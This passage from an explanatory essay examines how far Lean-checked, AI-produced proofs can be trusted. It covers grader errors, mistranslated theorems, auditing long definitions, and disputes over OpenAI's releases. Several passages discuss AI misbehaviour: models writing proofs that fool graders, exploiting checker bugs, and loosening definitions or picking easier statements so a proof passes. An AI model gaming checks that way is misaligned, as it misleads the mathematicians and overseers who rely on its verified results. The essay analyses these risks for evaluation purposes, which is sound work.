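| Fermat's Last Theorem | Claude | 13 million | 11 days | The statement and occasional priorities |
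| Stacks Project | Axiom's agents | About 16 million | Not given | The original text, a loose hierarchy and advice on style |
| Riemann Hypothesis | Claude | 17.4 million | About six weeks, including the search for a proof | The direction of the research |

The times in the table are not directly comparable. The time for sphere packing leaves out the mathematicians' preparation, and the time for Fermat's Last Theorem leaves out the failed attempts.

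### What the reward teaches

In reinforcement learning, mistaken rewards do the most damage on hard problems, where correct answers are rare. Suppose 1 per cent of a model's attempted proofs are correct, and a grader accepts all of these but also 5 per cent of the wrong ones. Out of 10,000 attempts, 100 correct proofs and 495 wrong ones earn a reward. About 83 per cent of the rewards go to wrong proofs, so training mostly teaches the model to write errors that the grader misses.

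Developers who train models on prose proofs need another model to grade them. MiniMax's *MaxProof* describes such a system, in which improving the grader is a major part of the work. With this system, the company's M3 model exceeded the gold-medal threshold on problems from the 2025 Olympiad. But the grader can make mistakes, and these become harder to find as the prover gets better at writing persuasive proofs.

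Lean's kernel almost never accepts a wrong proof by accident. Checking a proof takes little compute, and the result does not depend on how persuasive the proof sounds. Training can also continue on problems that no person has solved. The main danger is that the model finds and exploits a bug in the checker.

Even with a perfect checker, the reward depends only on whether the proof is valid. If an honest model and a deceptive one submit the same proof, they get the same reward, so this training does not favour the honest one. The reward also does not depend on whether the model's English summary is accurate, its estimate of the remaining work is realistic, or it would mention a flaw that nobody asked about. A model may behave well in these ways because of other training, but its record of accepted proofs is poor evidence that it does.

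The Fermat project illustrates the difference between a model's checked and unchecked work. The kernel accepted every theorem in the final proof. But Claude approved false lemmas as a reviewer and misremembered a standard fact about quaternion algebras before correcting itself. One agent also expected a step to take weeks, and Claude finished it in just over two hours. These look like honest mistakes, and some of Claude's unchecked work was careful. On the last evening, one agent explained that the theorem was only "proved on prove2me, pending the independent re-check". Claude chose most of the excerpts that Anthropic published, so they show little about how often it was careful or careless. If someone asks the same model whether a Lean statement matches the theorem in a paper, they are relying on its unchecked judgement, because the kernel has no access to the paper.

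## How accurately can AI translate a theorem into formal language?

Autoformalization is the use of AI to translate ordinary mathematical text into a proof assistant's language. The proof assistant's kernel catches errors in a formal proof, but it can't detect when the formal statement differs from the intended theorem. One test suggests that the best AI models of 2026 mistranslate only a few per cent of textbook theorems, although nobody has measured their error rate directly. In that test, a system built on an older model got about 30 per cent wrong, even counting only the translations that Lean accepted as well-formed.

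A valid proof of a mistranslated theorem can be worse than no proof, because people may stop working on a question that is still open, cite the supposed answer and build on it. The harm occurs mostly outside Lean. A lemma that the kernel has correctly accepted is true as written, so it can't make later Lean proofs wrong, but people who know only its English description may believe something false.

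### Two theorems and how to get them wrong

Buzzard's faulty version of Fermat's Last Theorem looks like this in Lean:

```
theorem flt_wrong (n : ℕ) (hn : 3 ≤ n) (a b c : ℕ) :
    a ^ n + b ^ n ≠ c ^ n
```

This statement is false in Lean, where the natural numbers include 0, because aⁿ + 0ⁿ = aⁿ for every a. It is correct for the many mathematicians who start the natural numbers at 1. The statement that Anthropic's agents proved has three more hypotheses: 0 < a, 0 < b and 0 < c (reproduced in Asher, 2026, *What did the Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem formalize?*). The kind of number matters too. *Fermat Refuted* points out that if the numbers can be any positive reals, the equation always has a solution, because c can be the nth root of aⁿ + bⁿ.

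A different mistake makes the theorem too easy. Suppose a translator includes the three missing hypotheses but adds a fourth, c ≤ a. Then cⁿ ≤ aⁿ < aⁿ + bⁿ, and the theorem has a one-line proof. Any solution of Fermat's equation would have c larger than a, so the extra hypothesis excludes every possible counterexample.

The error can also be outside the theorem's statement. In June 2023, Jireh Loreaux posted a joke proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in the Lean community's chat. An earlier line in the file made every power equal to 1, which turned Fermat's equation into 1 + 1 = 1.

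Mohammad and Sheikh (2026), in *The Faithfulness Gap*, use the extreme value theorem as their example: every continuous function on a compact set attains its maximum. A set of real numbers is compact if it is closed and bounded, like the interval from 0 to 1 with both endpoints. A correct translation is:

```
theorem evt {K : Set ℝ} (hK : IsCompact K) (hne : K.Nonempty)
    {f : ℝ → ℝ} (hf : ContinuousOn f K) :
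    ∃ x ∈ K, ∀ y ∈ K, f y ≤ f x
```

The last line means that K contains a point x where f is at least as large as at every point y of K. The theorem is false without the hypothesis `hne`, that K is not empty, because the empty set is compact but contains no points. The English sentence doesn't mention this condition, so a word-for-word translation would be false. A good translator has to add what mathematicians take for granted.

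Reversing the quantifiers, "there exists" and "for all", gives a different conclusion:

```
∀ y ∈ K, ∃ x ∈ K, f y ≤ f x
```

Now x can depend on y, so x = y always works, for every function on every set. For example, f(x) = x has no maximum on the numbers from 0 up to but not including 1, yet it satisfies this version. Lean accepts the statement and a very short proof of it.

### Kinds of error

The most common errors fall into a few types:

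| Error | Example | Resulting statement |
|---|---|---|
| Missing hypothesis | Extreme value theorem without "K is not empty" | False |
| Contradictory hypotheses | Any claim about a number n with n < 3 and n > 5 | True but empty |
| Hypothesis that excludes the hard cases | Fermat's Last Theorem with c ≤ a | True but easy |
| Quantifiers in the wrong order | Extreme value theorem with x depending on y | True but trivial |
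| Wrong domain | Fermat's Last Theorem for positive real numbers | False |
| Overlooked library convention | A set of matrices closed under inverses | False |
| Condition that always holds | A test for when a function has a logarithm | False |

Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026) found the last two examples in an AI agent's output and describe them in *Beyond Compilation*. Mathlib gives operations a value even where ordinary mathematics leaves them undefined. Dividing a real number by zero gives 0, for instance, and a matrix with no inverse gets the zero matrix as its "inverse". The agent had to translate the claim that a nonempty set of square matrices contains the identity matrix if it is closed under products and inverses. The set containing only the zero matrix meets these conditions in Mathlib but doesn't contain the identity. The textbook's claim was tacitly about invertible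 matrices.

The other theorem gives two conditions for an analytic function g to have a logarithm: g is never zero, and it maps every loop to a loop that can shrink to a point without crossing zero. The agent's version of the second condition never used the original loop, so a loop that stays at one point always satisfied it. The agent's version of the theorem therefore reduced to the claim that every analytic function without zeros has a logarithm. The function g(z) = z on the complex plane without 0 is a counterexample.

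A false translation wastes effort, but a strong prover will often reveal the error by disproving it. This check misses translations that are true but easier to prove than the original theorem.

Mohammad and Sheikh report a pilot study in which 19 per cent of an AI system's translations of graduate-level analysis had at least one of these errors. This is only a rough indication, because they don't describe how people labelled the outputs, and the paper contains mistakes of its own. For example, it treats replacing "group" with "monoid" as a harmless difference of convention in the theorem that a group homomorphism is injective if its kernel is trivial. A monoid is like a group whose elements need not have inverses, and the theorem is false for monoids. One counterexample maps 0 to 0 and every positive whole number to 1, where numbers are combined by addition before the map and by taking the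 larger one after it. Only 0 maps to 0, so the kernel is trivial, but the map isn't injective because 1 and 2 both map to 1.

### How current systems translate

Pu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *MathForm*, describe a typical system. It produced training data for a translation model in these steps:

1. A language model decides which mathematical concepts the statement needs and searches Mathlib for them.
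2. The model writes a Lean statement using the search results.
3. Lean compiles the statement and reports any errors.
4. Another language model compares the Lean statement with the original and describes any difference in meaning.
5. If either check fails, the process starts again with the feedback, for at most three rounds.

This produced about 367,000 pairs of English and Lean statements, 31 per cent of them in the second or third round. The team trained a model with 8 billion parameters on the pairs, then used reinforcement learning that rewarded a translation only when it compiled and an AI judge considered it consistent with the original.

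The model made eight attempts to translate each problem. On average over six benchmarks, at least one attempt compiled for 88 per cent of the problems, and at least one passed a consistency check for 72 per cent. On the hardest benchmark, which covers advanced algebra, the figures were 54 and 37 per cent. These rates should be lower for a single attempt, and a user who gets eight translations has to work out which is right.

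Feedback from Lean helps a model write many more faithful translations, but also more that compile and are wrong. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 without tools produced translations that compiled for 54 of 227 problems, and AI judges accepted 45 of them as faithful. With compiler feedback, 203 compiled and the judges accepted 127. The number that compiled but were rejected therefore rose from 9 to 76. A model can remove a compiler error by changing what the theorem says. Across all runs with feedback, the judges accepted 83 per cent of translations that took one or two steps but 11.5 per cent of those that took 19 to 24, presumably partly because harder problems took more steps.

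Adding an AI judge to the loop doesn't always help. Xu, Quan and Freitas (2026), in *Reasoning without Gold Standards*, analyse what happens when one adds a check to a system that keeps producing candidates until one passes. Let c be the fraction of problems for which the system originally returns a correct translation and w the fraction for which it returns a wrong one. If the new check rejects a fraction f of those correct translations and accepts a fraction m of the wrong ones, the new fraction of wrong results lies in this range:

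```
m × w  ≤  new w  ≤  w + c × f
```

Suppose c is 70 per cent, w is 20 per cent, f is 5 per cent and m is 40 per cent. The new w is then between 8 and 23.5 per cent. It can rise because rejecting a correct translation keeps the search going, and a later, wrong candidate may pass. The result assumes that the added check doesn't change the sequence of candidates, but in a real loop the check's feedback does change it. Xu and colleagues show that revisions can make a correct translation wrong, especially if the system puts progress with Lean ahead of the judge's warnings. Their experiments are weaker evidence than the mathematics, because the same model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, wrote the translations and judged their faithfulness in the final scoring.

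### Ways to measure faithfulness

Mohammad and Sheikh compared several measures on a benchmark of correct and incorrect translations. With false alarms at about 3 per cent or less, the measures caught these shares of the incorrect ones:

| Measure | Wrong translations caught |
|---|---|
| Does it compile? | 11% |
| Does its text resemble a reference translation? | 30% |
| Can a program prove it? | 41% |
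| Does it match when translated back into English? | 59% |
| Does an AI judge consider it faithful? | 63% |
| Does it have the right logical consequences? | 90% |

They made the incorrect translations by altering expert-checked statements according to fixed rules. The labels are therefore clear, but the errors may not resemble those that AI systems make. They also designed the last measure themselves, to look for the same kinds of error that they had put into the benchmark. On a separate set of 384 AI translations that two experts had labelled, it still agreed with the experts more than the AI judge did, scoring 0.77 against 0.58 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect.

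*Comparison with a reference* fails when two people write the same claim differently. "Every n has property P" and "no n lacks property P" mean the same but share few symbols. The reference can also be wrong. Min, He and colleagues (2026) report in *Theory-Level Autoformalization* that researchers corrected 118 of the 371 human-written translations in ProofNet, a widely used benchmark, and at least 58 of the 672 in PutnamBench, another benchmark.

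*Proving equivalence* avoids the problem of wording. Lean has to prove that the translation holds exactly when the reference does. However, any two theorems are equivalent in this sense. Given proofs of 1 + 1 = 2 and of Fermat's Last Theorem, one can prove that each implies the other by ignoring the hypothesis and proving the conclusion. Checkers therefore restrict the methods an equivalence proof can use. According to Min and colleagues, one of the best checkers is right 98 per cent of the time when it labels two statements equivalent, but it identifies only 48 per cent of equivalent pairs. It can also still treat two different easy facts as equivalent, such as n × 1 = n and n + 0 = n.

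*Testing logical consequences* has the same weakness. In Mohammad and Sheikh's method, an AI writes claims that should or shouldn't follow from the original theorem and translates them into Lean, and a program tests which of them follow from the candidate translation. Their definition of faithfulness requires only that a candidate be provably equivalent to an acceptable translation. The extreme value theorem with reversed quantifiers meets that definition, because it and the correct version are both provable and therefore provably equivalent. The method can tell them apart only because its prover is limited and stops after 30 seconds. With a perfect prover, it would never flag a provable mistranslation of a true theorem.

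In *translating back*, an AI turns the Lean statement into English so that a person or another AI can compare it with the original. If the theorem is famous, the AI may recognise it and give its usual statement instead of translating the Lean.

*AI judges and expert readers* can consider what the author meant, but both make mistakes. Zhang and colleagues' study gives the best evidence of how many.

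### The 227 textbook statements

Zhang and colleagues took 227 statements from four open textbooks on algebra, topology, and real and complex analysis. They accepted a translation if it compiled and both GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini-2.5-Pro gave it at least 9 out of 10 for faithfulness. For two newer models, GPT-5.2 was the only judge.

| System | Compiled | Accepted | Rejections that were real errors | Who checked the rejections |
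|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, one attempt | 23.8% | 19.8% | 7 of 9 | AI reviewers |
| GPT-5.2 agent with tools | 87.2% | 57.7% | 54 of 67 | Three people |
| GPT-6 Astra, one attempt | 94.3% | 83.3% | 1 of 25 | AI reviewers |
| Claude Opus 5.5, one attempt | 96.0% | 83.3% | 3 of 29 | AI reviewers |

Human judgement is the ground truth for the agent's translations. Three reviewers examined every translation that compiled but failed the criterion, and a majority judged 54 of them wrong. An expert also examined a sample of 70 accepted translations and found 3 wrong. If that rate holds for all accepted translations, about 60 of the agent's 198 compiling translations (30 per cent) were wrong.

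The evidence for the newer models is weaker. Claude Opus 5.5 reviewed the rejections first, including those of its own translations, and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol then checked the reviews. On 69 translations that people had labelled, this procedure found 47 of the 57 errors. Nobody reviewed the newer models' accepted translations. If 3 in 70 of those were wrong too, both models would have an error rate of 4 or 5 per cent. The true rate may well be lower, because a better translator makes fewer errors for the judge to miss. The textbooks are also public, so the models' training data may have included the statements.

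One of Claude Opus 5.5's errors was subtle. In translating a statement about the number of different groups of a given size, Opus needed to compare different multiplications, but Lean automatically supplied a standard one. The resulting formula always equaled 1, when it should give 2 for size 4.

The judge's rejections were much weaker evidence of an error for the newer models than for the agent. Suppose a judge rejects 10 per cent of faithful translations and accepts 10 per cent of unfaithful ones. If 300 of 1,000 translations are unfaithful, it rejects 270 of them and 70 faithful ones, so 79 per cent of its rejections are correct. If only 10 are unfaithful, it rejects 9 of them and 99 faithful ones, so only 8 per cent are correct. GPT-5.2 once graded two essentially identical translations 10 and 2.

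Expert readers are also an imperfect standard. On the 69 labelled translations, pairs of reviewers agreed only 70 to 75 per cent of the time. Their grades for the faulty statement about matrices were 10, 5 and 2. In two other cases, the majority approved a translation that Lean later confirmed was wrong. One of these omitted the hypothesis a ≤ b, without which the statement was false.

### Translations that correct the original

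Translating a whole proof is harder, and mistakes in the original create a further problem. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Proof Autoformalization in Lean 4*, Gui, Yang and Shi (2026) made 2,637 small edits to competition problems and their proofs, such as changing a number or reversing an inequality. A faithful translation would carry the change into Lean, where the checker could expose it.

Most models restored the original text when translating an edited proof into Lean. In one case, the edited proof said to rewrite 4 as 5², but the Lean version had 4 = 2². Five of the seven models kept an edit to a number or symbol in only about 6 per cent of the outputs that could be classified. Two systems built for translating proofs kept such edits more often, in 42 and 26 per cent.

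Models followed edits to the theorem's statement more often, but Gemini-3.1-Pro still restored the original in at least 73 per cent of the classifiable cases. Someone who submits a slightly false theorem could therefore get back a valid proof of the correct version and conclude that their own version was right.

The ground truth is fairly solid. A script confirmed that each edit changed only one place in the text, and although an AI judge labelled the outputs, for numbers and symbols it only had to check which version appeared. The models and prompts are a bigger limitation. Most of the models are small, and the prompts asked for Lean code that compiles, which is a reason to correct mistakes. Larger models told to preserve errors might do much better.

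A Lean proof can also establish the right theorem without confirming the papers behind it. Xena's *FLT* (2026) identifies the source of Anthropic's Fermat proof as a 1995 exposition of Wiles's argument. Asher had one AI agent compare selected parts of the papers with the Lean code and a second agent challenge its findings. Some of the Lean lemmas cover only the special curves the proof needs, and others use definitions that differ from the papers'. None of the differences was a mathematical error, but the papers' general theorems remain unchecked wherever the Lean code proves only a special case.

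### Why no program can certify a translation

To prove that a Lean statement is faithful to an English one, a program would need a precise account of what the English means. That account would itself be a translation into a formal language, and someone would have to establish that it was faithful too. A program can compare two formal statements with mathematical certainty, but a person or an AI still has to read the English and judge what it means.

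The English statement often isn't enough to determine the correct translation. Zhang and colleagues flagged 18 of their 227 statements as either false as written or missing context that was lost when they were taken out of the book. A translator can reproduce such a statement literally or repair it, and the right choice depends on what the user wants.

Min and colleagues argue that people disagree about what counts as the same claim, even when comparing formal statements. Their example is the claim that the integral of 2x³ ln(x² + 1) from 0 to 1 is positive. Everyone would accept swapping x² and 1 inside the logarithm. The integral equals 1/4, so "1/4 > 0" is also equivalent, but most people would call it a bad translation.

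Formal tests can still find errors. A user can prove in Lean that some object satisfies all the hypotheses, which rules out a contradiction among them. They can also try cases with known answers. The reversed extreme value theorem fails such a test, because its conclusion holds for a function that has no maximum. As with a program, a translation can pass its tests and still contain mistakes.

### Translating the same theorem twice

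Another approach is to have several AI systems translate a theorem separately and then prove in Lean that their versions are equivalent. This catches random slips well. If two translators each independently get 10 per cent of statements wrong, both are wrong on only 1 per cent, and even then they seldom make the same mistake.

Translators who read the same text can make the same mistake, such as missing an unstated condition or misunderstanding an unfamiliar Mathlib convention. If 5 per cent of statements contain something that misleads every translator, at least 5 per cent will be translated wrongly, however many translators agree. Language models learn from similar data, so they probably share more errors than this example suggests. Copies of the same model would share the most.

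Failure to prove two translations equivalent is also hard to interpret. Zhang and colleagues tested 137 pairs of accepted translations that expressed the same theorem in different ways, and their program proved 67 of the pairs equivalent. The other 70 may be equivalent too, since the program just didn't find a proof. Such pairs are worth checking by hand, but they aren't evidence of an error.

Checking whether two formal versions of a theorem are equivalent is most useful before anyone has proved the theorem. For an open conjecture, a proof of equivalence has to connect the two versions, because nobody can prove each one separately. Once an AI has proved both, the equivalence follows automatically and doesn't show that they mean the same thing. A user who doesn't trust the AI should therefore settle the formal statement first, using translators other than the one that will write the proof,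 because that one could choose a statement that is easier to prove.

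## Who checks that a long formal statement means what it should?

A formal statement includes every definition it uses, directly or indirectly, so all of these definitions belong to the trusted base. In modern geometry or group theory, they can run to thousands of lines, and sometimes nobody has read them all.

### A definition that passes every check

Sonny, in *What “Lean-Verified” Means, and What It Does Not*, put small Lean files with deliberate flaws through a series of automatic checks. Three of the flawed files passed everything, including a replay through Lean's kernel and a run of nanoda. One proved 2 + 2 = 5 in a number system with a single member, where all numbers are equal. Another proved it after changing the meaning of the plus sign. The third had a faulty definition of a prime number, with the same mistake as this one:

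```
def MyPrime (n : ℕ) : Prop :=
  ∀ d : ℕ, d ∣ n → d = 1 ∨ d = n
```

In words, a number is prime if nothing divides it except 1 and itself. The definition should also require the number to be at least 2, because otherwise 1 counts as prime.

Some theorems about primes remain true if a definition mistakenly counts 1 as prime. There are still infinitely many "primes", and Lean would accept a proof of that. But numbers above 1 no longer factor into primes in only one way, because 6 is both 2 × 3 and 1 × 2 × 3.

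A slip like this can happen in many places in a long statement. If a statement depends on 300 definitions and each has a 1 per cent chance of being wrong, the chance that at least one is wrong is 95 per cent. But a reader can skip any definition that appears only inside proofs.

### Two very long statements

The Hodge conjecture, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, is about shapes defined by polynomial equations. Roughly, the conjecture is that certain features of such a shape, called Hodge classes, all come from smaller shapes of the same kind inside it. The cycle class map links the smaller shapes to these features, but Mathlib doesn't yet define it. Someone has submitted a formal statement of the conjecture to *Formal Conjectures*, a Google DeepMind collection that is open to corrections. According to Xena, the formal statement relied on more than 10,000 lines of code beyond Mathlib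 in November 2026.

Mistakes in those lines could make the formal conjecture too easy or too hard to prove. It would be trivially true if the definition of a Hodge class allowed only zero, and false if the cycle class map sent every smaller shape to zero. Since nobody has proved or refuted the real conjecture, failing to prove the formal version would give little evidence of which kind of mistake it contains, if any.

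The second case is the classification of finite simple groups, which mathematicians have already proved on paper. These groups are the building blocks of all finite groups, much as primes are of whole numbers. The theorem is that every finite simple group is a cyclic group of prime order, an alternating group, a group of Lie type or one of 26 exceptions called the sporadic groups (Testa 2026, *CFSG*).

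Axiom, the company that formalized the Stacks Project, has announced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups. The theorem is stated in about five lines in Tau Ceti, a Lean library. According to the project's description, *TauCeti*, AIs write and review the library's code, while people direct the work through separate roadmaps. The file with the theorem imports more than 250,000 lines, of which about 5,600 contain the definitions that matter to the theorem's meaning, including those of most sporadic groups. On 12 November, Buzzard wrote on Xena that he had not yet met anyone who claimed to have checked the sporadic groups carefully. At a minute per line, reading the 5,600 lines would take about 93 hours, not counting time to compare them with the literature.

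The figure of 10,000 lines may include supporting proofs, so the Hodge statement isn't necessarily twice as much work to read. Some Lean experts had hoped to avoid this situation with the classification. In 2024, Johan Commelin wrote in the Lean community's chat that people should write the statement by hand even if AI did the proofs.

### OpenAI's October release

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 papers by an unreleased model that had worked on about 4,000 problems. The papers form 372 families, each of which can include a main result, its consequences and alternative proofs, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*.

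OpenAI withdrew three of the papers the next day. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two used, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that the company also revised 14 others, repairing proofs or correcting claims in some of them. Mehta's total of 719 presumably excludes the three withdrawn papers.

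None of the three papers had Lean code, but this is weak evidence that the code made the other papers more reliable. More than half of the papers in the release had no Lean code, and the three had the same error, so the absence of Lean code in all three could easily be due to chance.

Sources disagree about how much of the release came with Lean code:

- Xena puts it at around 45 per cent of the papers, or about 325, but also mentions 290 theorems with Lean code, which would be 40 per cent if each belonged to a different paper.
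- Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) gives about 42 per cent of the main results, based on OpenAI's repository.
- Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* relays an OpenAI representative's estimate that about half of the results came out without full verification.

Most of the disagreement probably comes from whether the reports count papers, theorems or main results. Several papers in a family could share one Lean theorem. OpenAI also promised to add more Lean code over time, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model*, but such additions can't fully explain the disagreement because the 42 per cent figure comes from the latest of these reports.

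All these figures overstate how many main theorems Lean has checked, because in about 38 of the 290 cases the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. If the same proportion holds for all the papers with code, between 35 and 40 per cent of the papers in the release have Lean code for their main theorem. Buzzard has the impression that OpenAI published before some of the formalizations were complete. Another reader, theHigherGeometer (2026), believes that the paper on the homotopy hypothesis, a question in topology, has this problem too.

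Anyone who knows Lean can usually spot such a mismatch by comparing the paper with the code, but someone has to do this for every paper. Infobae reports that Buzzard looked at 30 of the number theory papers and found seven relevant, and that only one of those seven had a proof checked in Lean. He wrote in November that people had not yet done the necessary tests on many of the papers, though he had no reason to expect failures.

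### The Navier–Stokes dispute

A month earlier, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) had announced a solution to another of the Clay Institute's problems. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how a fluid moves:

```
∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u = ν Δu − ∇p + f        div u = 0
```

Here u is the fluid's velocity, p its pressure and ν its viscosity, and f is an external force such as stirring. The first equation is Newton's law that force produces acceleration, and the second means that the fluid can't be compressed. The official problem, which Charles Fefferman wrote for the institute, asks for a proof of any one of four statements:

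- **A.** With no external force, a fluid that starts out moving smoothly has a smooth solution for all time.
- **B.** The same is true if the flow repeats periodically in space.
- **C.** For some smooth starting motion and some smooth external force, there is no smooth solution with bounded energy for all time.
- **D.** The same failure can occur if the flow repeats periodically in space.

OpenAI says that its agents proved C and D. In their example, a smooth force acts on a fluid that starts at rest, and the fluid's speed grows without limit in a finite time although its total energy stays finite. GPT-6 Astra then spent 17 hours formalizing and verifying the proof in Lean.

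Critics object to the external force in OpenAI's theorem. A has no external force and C allows one, so both could be true. The theorem leaves open whether a fluid with no external force can break down in this way, which many people would consider the real question. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* calls forcing the crux, and takes the company's decision not to claim the $1 million prize as a sign that OpenAI doubted whether the result met the criteria.

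OpenAI replies that C and D are part of the official problem. It also points out that the force stays smooth throughout, so the breakdown comes from the fluid's motion and not from an infinite applied force. The company says it published the result to report on AI progress, and a company might have many reasons to decline a prize.

OpenAI has the better argument if the problem is judged by its official wording. If the Lean theorem is a faithful version of C, the proof settles the problem as Fefferman wrote it. But a theorem can match the official text and still not answer the question that made people care about the problem. De Moura told Superinteressante that the proof had passed checkers that members of the Lean community built themselves. That supports the proof, but it doesn't address the objection about the force.

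The accompanying paper has a separate problem. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge found that the Lean proof doesn't correspond to the one in the paper. Hansen thinks the Lean code does contain a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. If so, the theorem is still sound, but mathematicians who study the paper to learn why it is true are reading an argument that Lean hasn't checked.

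A similar dispute followed in the autumn, when OpenAI claimed to have proved the existence of Yang–Mills theory, part of a Millennium problem in physics. Peter Woit's *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* argues that the released Lean theorem proves less than the official problem requires. According to Woit, the theorem shows that a series of approximations has a limit, but the official text requires that kind of existence proof to establish certain properties of the limit as well. If he is right, this is a more serious failing than the one in the Navier–Stokes case, where the official text explicitly allows a force.

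### Ways to audit a statement

*A short trusted file*, like the challenge in Comparator, reduces the reading if it relies mainly on existing library definitions. Problems for Lean's AI formalization leaderboard, for instance, should need mostly Mathlib definitions and perhaps a page of further setup. But a file can also be short because it imports the difficult definitions. A trusted file for the classification theorem could be a few lines long and still depend on the 5,600 lines in Tau Ceti.

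Vetted definitions are safer because many people have read them and used them in other theorems, which tends to expose mistakes. A correct definition can still be the wrong one for a particular statement. In Lean, subtracting 5 from 3 gives 0 if both are natural numbers, so a statement that uses subtraction may not mean what a newcomer expects.

*Test lemmas and examples* show whether a definition gives the right answer in known cases. `MyPrime` correctly classifies every number from 2 upwards, so a tester would find the mistake only by trying 1. For a sporadic group, one obvious test is to count its elements. In 2019, participants in the Lean community's chat discussed whether the number of elements would be enough to specify some of these groups. The number isn't enough for simple groups in general, since two different ones have 20,160 elements, so the test also needs a theorem that only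 one simple group has the size in question.

*Comparison with an independent version* is more thorough. A proof that `MyPrime` agrees with Mathlib's definition of a prime would fail at n = 1. *Formal Abstract of the CFSG* (van Doorn, 2019) gives a human-written statement of the classification theorem in an earlier version of Lean. An auditor would have to compare the two versions group by group, because any two proved theorems are trivially equivalent in Lean, so a proof of equivalence would not show that they mean the same thing.

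Even so, both versions could contain the same misprint from the same reference book. Van Doorn's file also uses an axiom that lets him omit proofs, so no proof of the classification has tested his definitions. A definition built in a different way would help. *Formalisation of the finite simple Conway groups in Lean*, a thesis at Utrecht University, constructs the Conway groups from a lattice in 24 dimensions, but these are only a few of the 26 sporadic groups.

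*Deriving known consequences* tests how definitions behave in use. An attempt to prove that factorization into primes is unique would expose the mistake in `MyPrime`, but a proof that there are infinitely many primes would not. For the classification, an auditor could try to derive that two elements are enough to generate any finite simple group. The known proofs go through the list of groups, so this would test the list. If a consequence has an easier proof that avoids the definitions, a prover may find that proof instead, which would leave the definitions untested.

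### Does a proof support its own definitions?

Buzzard writes that the strongest evidence for Axiom's formal statement, by far, is that Axiom's code proves it. How much a proof helps depends on how often the author would be able to prove a wrong statement. Let e be the chance that the statement is wrong before anyone proves it, f the chance that the author proves it if it is wrong, and g the chance that the author proves it if it is right. After a proof appears, the chance that the statement is wrong is:

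```
P(wrong | proved) = e × f / (e × f + (1 − e) × g)
```

Suppose e is 50 per cent and g is 90 per cent. If the author makes honest mistakes, most of which make the statement false, f might be 5 per cent. A proof then cuts the chance of an error from 50 to about 5 per cent. If the author deliberately chooses wrong definitions that make the theorem provable, f is close to 100 per cent, and the chance of an error after the proof is 53 per cent, so the proof provides no reassurance.

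The classification theorem is a good case for Buzzard's argument because many mistakes in its formal statement would make the statement false. If Tau Ceti's definition of the Monster, the largest sporadic group, described some other group, the real Monster would be missing from the list. It would then be a counterexample, and the statement could not be proved.

But the argument works only for mistakes that leave a group out. A definition that is too broad makes the theorem easier to prove. For example, if one of the families on the list included every finite simple group, the theorem would be trivial. Proving that every group on the list is simple would catch some definitions that are too broad, but not this one.

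Nobody has given any reason to suspect that Axiom chose its definitions dishonestly, and it seems unlikely that an accident made the whole theorem trivial. Still, an AI could drift towards convenient definitions without intending to deceive. When a proof fails because a definition is wrong, the AI can correct the definition or loosen it until the proof works, and a reward for accepted proofs favours whichever is easier.

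This is another reason to settle the statement, including its definitions, before the prover starts work. If a theorem already has a proof, an auditor could ask an unrelated AI to look for a much shorter one. A short proof of a famously hard theorem would suggest that a definition had made the theorem easier than it should be. But a clever author could make such a flaw hard to find, so a failed search would not show that the definitions are right.

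## What does a checked proof still not tell us?

A checked proof shows that its theorem is true if the checker is sound and the formal statement matches the intended claim. But the theorem may have been proved decades ago, or nobody may need it. Readers may also not understand why it is true, and they learn very little about the honesty of whoever wrote the proof.

### Old solutions and easy versions

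Paul Erdős posed more than 1,000 mathematical problems, which Thomas Bloom's website lists as open or solved. "Open" means roughly that at least one professional mathematician searched the internet for a published solution and didn't find one. In autumn 2025, OpenAI announced that GPT-5 had solved ten of the open problems. According to Spektrum's *KI-Beweis* (2025), the model had only found and reproduced existing, overlooked solutions online.

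This is useful work in its own right. Scientific American's *Is AI on the precipice of revolutionizing math?* describes how the mathematicians Mehtaab Sawhney and Mark Sellke used ChatGPT to find lost solutions to such problems. According to a later passage of the article, reposted by Human Progress, AI tools had helped move about 100 Erdős problems to "solved" since October. Most of that help was literature search, but in at least two cases a model found an original proof with little human input. Google's Gemini found a 1981 paper whose author had unknowingly solved one of the problems in a passing remark.

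A Lean proof can't show whether the AI came up with it or remembered it from training data. Lean's kernel checks only whether the proof establishes the statement, so it accepts a correct proof in either case. Epoch AI notes that it is often unclear how much of an announced solution was already in the literature, and hence in the model's training data. Developers also often leave out the number of attempts and the cost. Anyone who wants to judge an AI's ability from its proofs needs this information too.

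A problem can also be new and much easier than its reputation suggests. On 30 November 2025, Harmonic announced that Aristotle had solved Erdős problem 124, which had been open for more than 30 years, in six hours. The problem is about writing whole numbers as sums of powers. Take the numbers 3, 4 and 7, and allow each power of each number at most once. They meet the problem's condition:

```
1/(3 − 1) + 1/(4 − 1) + 1/(7 − 1) = 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/6 = 1
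```

The question is whether every sufficiently large whole number is a sum of such powers, for these three numbers and any others that meet the condition. A lot depends on whether 1 counts as a power. If it does, the available terms are 1, 1, 1, 3, 4, 7, 9, 16 and so on. By a known result called Brown's criterion, every positive whole number is a sum of terms from a list in increasing order if the list starts with 1 and no term exceeds the sum of all earlier terms by more than 1.

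This list meets the criterion. Let M be the next term. The powers of 3 already listed add up to at least (M − 1)/2, the powers of 4 to at least (M − 1)/3, and the powers of 7 to at least (M − 1)/6. Together they add up to at least M − 1, as required. Without the three 1s, the total is smaller by 3 and the argument fails.

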